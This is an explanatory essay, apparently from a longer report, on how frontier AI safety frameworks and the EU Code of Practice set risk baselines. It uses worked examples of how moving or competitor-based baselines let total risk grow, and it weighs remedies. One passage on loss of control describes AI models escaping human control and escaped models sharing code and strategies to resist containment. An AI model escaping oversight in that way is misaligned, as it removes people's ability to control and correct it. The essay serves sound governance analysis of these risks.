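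Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, reserves its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. The harm must be one that existing tools couldn't make possible at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. A model that makes an attack ten times easier doesn't uniquely enable it if a few experts could already carry it out, although Meta has a lower level for models that provide significant uplift. OpenAI acknowledges that its own criteria, including the "net new" test, drew partly on Meta's framework.

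Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, includes AI in the baseline. It considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models, so its baseline rises as those improve. The test in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, is whether a model gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The framework gives no date for this comparison, so its baseline can also rise as public research and tools improve. Amazon's planning trial quantified "material", but its control group used a search engine as it was at the time.

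### The EU's safe reference model

The EU has the clearest rule that compares one AI model with another. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

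The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. To serve as a safe reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation, with an acceptable result.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about it, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
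3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a comparison with that reference. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must not score higher than the reference, beyond a negligible margin of error, on any relevant, up-to-date benchmark that is quick to run. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards or access to more tools, that could reasonably increase the risk. Where information is uncertain, the company must leave a wide enough safety margin.

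As with MARIA, a good average can't make up for one dangerous skill. The benchmark condition is also statistically demanding. If a new model is only as capable as the model it is compared with, and chance affects each of ten benchmark results independently, it has about a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of the ten. With 868 questions per benchmark and scores near 30%, it would need a margin of about 4.4 percentage points on each to pass all ten 80% of the time. That margin is not negligible, so the allowance for small gains will probably matter in close cases.

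A company that passes saves work in three main ways. It doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk before release. It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model to study that risk afterward. And if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can skip the safety report updates it would otherwise have to send the EU's AI Office every six months. It still has to identify risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in the report.

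A company may therefore build a model that exceeds the reference, but it has to assess that model in full, and it may release it if the risks are acceptable. The company's own framework sets the acceptable level, so the EU's comparison depends on an absolute judgment that the company made earlier and reported to the AI Office. But models from before July 2025 can qualify as references without a full assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to think they are unsafe. This is looser than the French rail rule, which requires a record of safe service.

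The rule mostly helps a company that compares its own models. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about a model it built, but a company rarely knows that much about a rival's closed model. An open-weight model is easier to study, but its developer may not have disclosed everything that matters. In a typical case, a company fully assesses a large model in March and releases a smaller, cheaper version in May. The smaller model scores lower on every test and has the same safeguards, so repeating the outside evaluation would add little. The company's next flagship would normally score higher and need the full process.

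Under the Code, if a reference model turns out to be unsafe and loses its status as a reference, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for the models that relied on it, or to complete the work it skipped for those models. None of the company frameworks has a similar rule.

The table lists the main baselines, including who can change them.

| Document | Baseline | Fixed or moving | Who may change it |
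|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Tools of 2021; researchers and progress of 2024 | Fixed | OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models |
| The same, section 4.3 | A rival's weaker safeguards | Moving | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Tools of 2021 for tier 2 in biology and chemistry; public information for tier 1 | Fixed for tier 2, moving for tier 1 | OpenAI |
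| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Search engines, textbooks and existing defenses, without rivals' models | Moving, but not with rivals' models | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026: new weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | Fixed | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust |
| The same: marginal risk analysis | Other developers' systems | Moving | Rivals, through their releases; the board and trust must approve decisions that rely heavily on it |
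| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Historical rates of AI progress; no date for weapons | Not specified | Google DeepMind |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools without frontier AI | Moving | Meta |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Moving | Microsoft |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and tools | Moving | Amazon |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A safe reference model for each risk | Moves when a company chooses another model that qualifies | The company chooses the model; the AI Office oversees revisions of the criteria |

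## How a moving baseline lets total risk grow

Suppose a company may release a model only if it is at most 5% riskier than the company's previous one. The first model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each later model is 5% riskier than the one before. After 20 more releases, all within the cap, the chance has grown by a factor of $1.05^{20}\approx2.65$, to about one in 377.

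Risk grows faster when several companies share a baseline. Suppose four companies take turns, each releasing a model every three months and comparing it with the riskiest model anyone has released. They make 20 releases in 15 months, which would take one company five years. After five years they have made 80 releases. The newest model is then about $1.05^{80}\approx50$ times as risky as the first, and its yearly chance of causing a disaster is nearly 5%. Each company's new model is about 22% riskier than its previous one, because its three rivals have raised the baseline in the meantime.

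These figures are for a single model, but total risk can be higher because people keep using old models. If all 21 models in the one-company example stay in use and their risks add up, the total is about 36 times the first model's risk. Even with a tolerance of zero, there would be 21 equally risky models in use.

Tests would probably miss each step. In the laboratory trial of novices, 6.6% of the people without AI finished the core tasks. A trial would need about 91,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in that rate, to 6.93%. After 20 such rises, the rate would be 17.5%, and a trial with about 140 people per group could detect the difference from 6.6%. Comparing a release with the starting point can therefore reveal growth that comparisons between neighboring releases would miss.

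### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The company in the example can truthfully report that its latest model is 5% riskier than the previous one or 165% riskier than the first. Alaga and Chen examine this choice of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A post-AI baseline, unlike a pre-AI one, rises whenever someone releases a riskier model. Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look safe enough against this rising baseline while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

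Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first two steps would make the growth visible without stopping it. The third requires someone to decide how much total risk is too much, which developers hoped to avoid by comparing risk to a baseline.

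The Frontier Model Forum calls gradual growth in total risk "risk creep". Several models can each add too little risk to count as a new danger, while the additions compound. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. If one company releases a single model ten times as risky as any other, a rule based on the riskiest available model immediately lets other companies do the same.

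Open-weight models make a post-AI baseline especially hard to lower, because nobody can recall the copies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but not as the only comparison. It rejects basing the decision to release an open-weight model on how much risk the model adds compared with the developer's previous open-weight release, and calls that approach a "slippery slope".

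A baseline can also move because a company edits its rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older version measured the acceleration of AI research against 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as an example. The newer one refers only to "historical rates". If those include recent years in which AI had already sped up research, the same pace looks less unusual. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a published explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitment.

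### What a company must know before it follows a rival

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. They explain that a company has to establish three things before it can weaken its safeguards on the grounds that a rival's are weaker:

1. The rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold.
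2. The rival doesn't have equivalent safeguards.
3. Weakening the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and test results that aren't comparable or that exaggerate what the model can do.

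Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A rival may keep some secret, and others don't show in the model's replies. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, and that competitive pressure may bias them toward thinking a rival's are worse.

Such mistakes can raise the baseline even with a tolerance of zero. Suppose companies try only to match the riskiest released model, but misjudge its risk by 10%, too high or too low equally often. When they overestimate it, they release a riskier model, which becomes the new baseline. Underestimates lead to safer models but don't lower the baseline, because the riskiest model is still on the market. After 20 releases, about ten overestimates have raised the risk by a factor of $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$,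 almost as much as the 5% rule allowed.

### When total risk would stay the same

In the third step, the company has to decide what increase would be "meaningful" and which safeguards it could weaken without causing one. Both decisions depend on the kind of harm.

If a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a rival's unprotected model already gives it, weakening another model's safeguards might change nothing. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this: the terrorist must know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable, because people may use a famous model without knowing that an obscure one would help them more, and an open-weight model can be hard to set up.

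They consider the last condition unlikely to hold. Suppose an attack has two stages. One model gives an attacker an 80% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing the second, and another model does the reverse. Either model alone gives an 8% chance of completing the attack, but an attacker who uses the better model for each stage has a 64% chance. Both models could pass a cap that compares their overall success rates, even though releasing the second would make a successful attack eight times as likely.

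Total accident risk stays the same only if weaker safeguards don't expose more people, which is unlikely because each company has its own users. Harm to institutions and markets may also grow as companies deploy more risky systems.

The argument for matching a rival is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99%. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could exchange code and strategies and become harder to contain.

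### Sudden and gradual erosion

Suppose a company could get all three judgments right. Williams and colleagues think safety standards could still erode in two ways.

One way total risk can grow is through a race to the bottom, in which a single company drops its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid being at a disadvantage. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. Stelling and colleagues describe the same dependence between frameworks, where a company that lowers its own standards also lowers the baseline that others use.

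The other is a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies make many small changes that each seem reasonable. No single company is responsible for the total, so the rise may go unnoticed unless a regulator or another body adds up the changes. Meta's framework shows how this could happen without carelessness. When Meta decides how to release a model below its highest threshold, it weighs the model's benefits as well as its risks. A risk that Meta accepts for those benefits can then enter a competitor's baseline, even if the competitor's model lacks them.

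### Whether others' recklessness is an excuse

Critics also reject competitor baselines on moral grounds, as in the earlier example of the two careless laboratories. "Everyone else does it" is a poor defense for endangering people who never agreed to the risk, though it can be a fair one for a small breach of etiquette.

When several companies create a risk together, each can appear to add very little. Suppose three companies each have an independent 70% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the first such system has a 50% chance of causing one. The risk is 48.7% with three companies and 45.5% with two. Each company can truthfully say that leaving would lower the risk by only about three percentage points, yet if all three stopped, the whole 48.7% would disappear. A rule that lets each company continue because its marginal contribution is small therefore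 allows the full 48.7% risk.

Courts in some jurisdictions already reject this defense. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. These courts would still hold every company liable. An AI company that dropped a safeguard because a rival had none could be in a worse position, since it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

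Judging a new risk by how much it adds to existing risk has a partial precedent in virus research, where people sometimes consider the added risk of one more laboratory low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly supervised, so a regulator has already had a chance to judge the existing risk.

### What can be said for a moving baseline

Fixed baselines become less informative with age, partly because researchers can't recreate the old internet for a control group. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, more people may succeed at a dangerous task with or without a model, and researchers who compared the results only with a 2021 baseline would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the model. This is a good reason to run a current control group as well, but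 the old figure still shows how much total risk has changed.

If anyone can download a model that answers a dangerous question, a company that refuses to answer it may also protect nobody and only inconvenience legitimate researchers. This argument is persuasive when an attacker would find the other model and get equally good help from it. It is a weaker reason to remove a safeguard against accidents, because the company's own users still benefit from that safeguard.

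The remaining argument is about competition. The Frontier Model Forum says that fixed standards could hold back careful developers and may be unsustainable without industry-wide rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

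A company that stops alone can make things worse, depending on where its customers go. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each. The careful company's model causes one serious accident a year per million users, and its rival's model causes three.

| What the careful company does | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| Continues with its safeguards | 40 |
| Stops, and all its users move to the rival | 60 |
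| Stops, and half its users move | 45 |
| Stops, and none of its users move | 30 |
| Continues, but weakens its safeguards to match the rival's | 60 |

In this example, stopping increases the number of accidents only if more than a third of the users move to the rival. Matching the rival's safeguards is as bad as the worst case of stopping. The competition argument can therefore support staying in the market, but it doesn't support lowering the company's standards unless the safeguards are so burdensome that keeping them would drive its users away.

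Critics think Anthropic's new policy gives up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first, and asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debate whether such commitments ever meant pausing even if rivals didn't. One quotes an early description in which developers would delay "if needed" and thinks it would be odd to assume this included an exception for what rivals do. The same description warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, in which case only responsible developers would keep them.

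### Remedies for baseline drift

The table applies six possible remedies to the company that makes 20 releases in five years. The first model's risk is 100, and each new model is as risky as the rule allows.

| Rule | Risk after 20 releases | Use in AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% above the previous model, with no remedy | 265 | |
| Fixed baseline: 5% above the first model | 105 | Some OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds have a fixed date |
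| Cumulative budget: 5% per release, but at most 25% above the first model | 125 | An idea only |
| Limited rate: 5% a year | 128 | An idea only |
| 5% per release, with both baselines reported | 265 | Partly in use |
| 5% per release, with only reviewed models as baselines | Up to 265 | The EU Code has a version of this |
| 5% per release, with outside approval of each change | Depends on the approver | Mostly proposed |

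A fixed baseline is the strictest remedy, because after the first increase the company has to offset any new danger with better safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's dated thresholds are less strict because they determine when a model needs more protection but don't directly limit the remaining risk. A company that can rewrite its own framework can also change the date in its thresholds.

A cumulative budget works like a fixed baseline with a larger tolerance, plus a limit on each step. Four full increases bring the risk to 122, so the fifth can add only 2.8%. Privacy budgets work similarly, but they have a theorem for adding up the losses. For AI risk, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge each danger separately and that methods for judging the total are underdeveloped. It is hard to add together deaths, financial losses and rights violations, and it is unclear whether one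 unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If several companies have to share a budget, someone also has to divide it among them.

A yearly limit on growth in risk stops a company from getting around a per-release limit by splitting a 20% increase into four releases of about 4.7% each. But the yearly limit has to cover the whole industry. If four companies may each add 5% a year to the riskiest model on the market, the risk grows by 22% a year and reaches 2.65 times its starting level after five years. Even an industry-wide limit only slows the growth, and at 5% a year the risk still doubles in a little over 14 years.

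Reporting both baselines would have shown the public a rise of 165% alongside the latest 5%. Anthropic already promises to report significant absolute risk even when its own models add little to it, but this promise does not commit it to publishing two measured comparisons. Companies can start reporting both baselines immediately, but doing so will only help if readers are able and willing to object.

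If the baseline leaves out models that never passed a safety review, a reckless developer can't raise everyone else's limit. But total risk can still grow slowly if the review only checks that each model is within 5% of the last approved one. The EU's safe reference model partly solves this, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment by passing a comparison apparently can't become the next reference. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether EU rules allow companies to base their safeguards against misuse and accidents on what competitors do, although comparisons with open-weight models appear acceptable for security against theft.

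The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company from falling behind its peers, but standards could still fall across the industry. Suppose five companies each block 99% of misuse and promise to match the average. If one drops to 49%, the average becomes 89%. If the other four then drop to 89%, the average becomes 81%, and it keeps falling toward 49% as they continue to match it.

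Outside approval is normal in aviation. Ziosi and colleagues note that the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. None of the company frameworks requires a regulator's permission to change a baseline. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve decisions that depend heavily on rivals' risks, and recommends that third parties eventually judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. Constantin reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up, but this is still a proposal. An approver who saw only the latest 5% increase could reasonably accept it 20 times, so each request should also show how far the risk has risen since the start.
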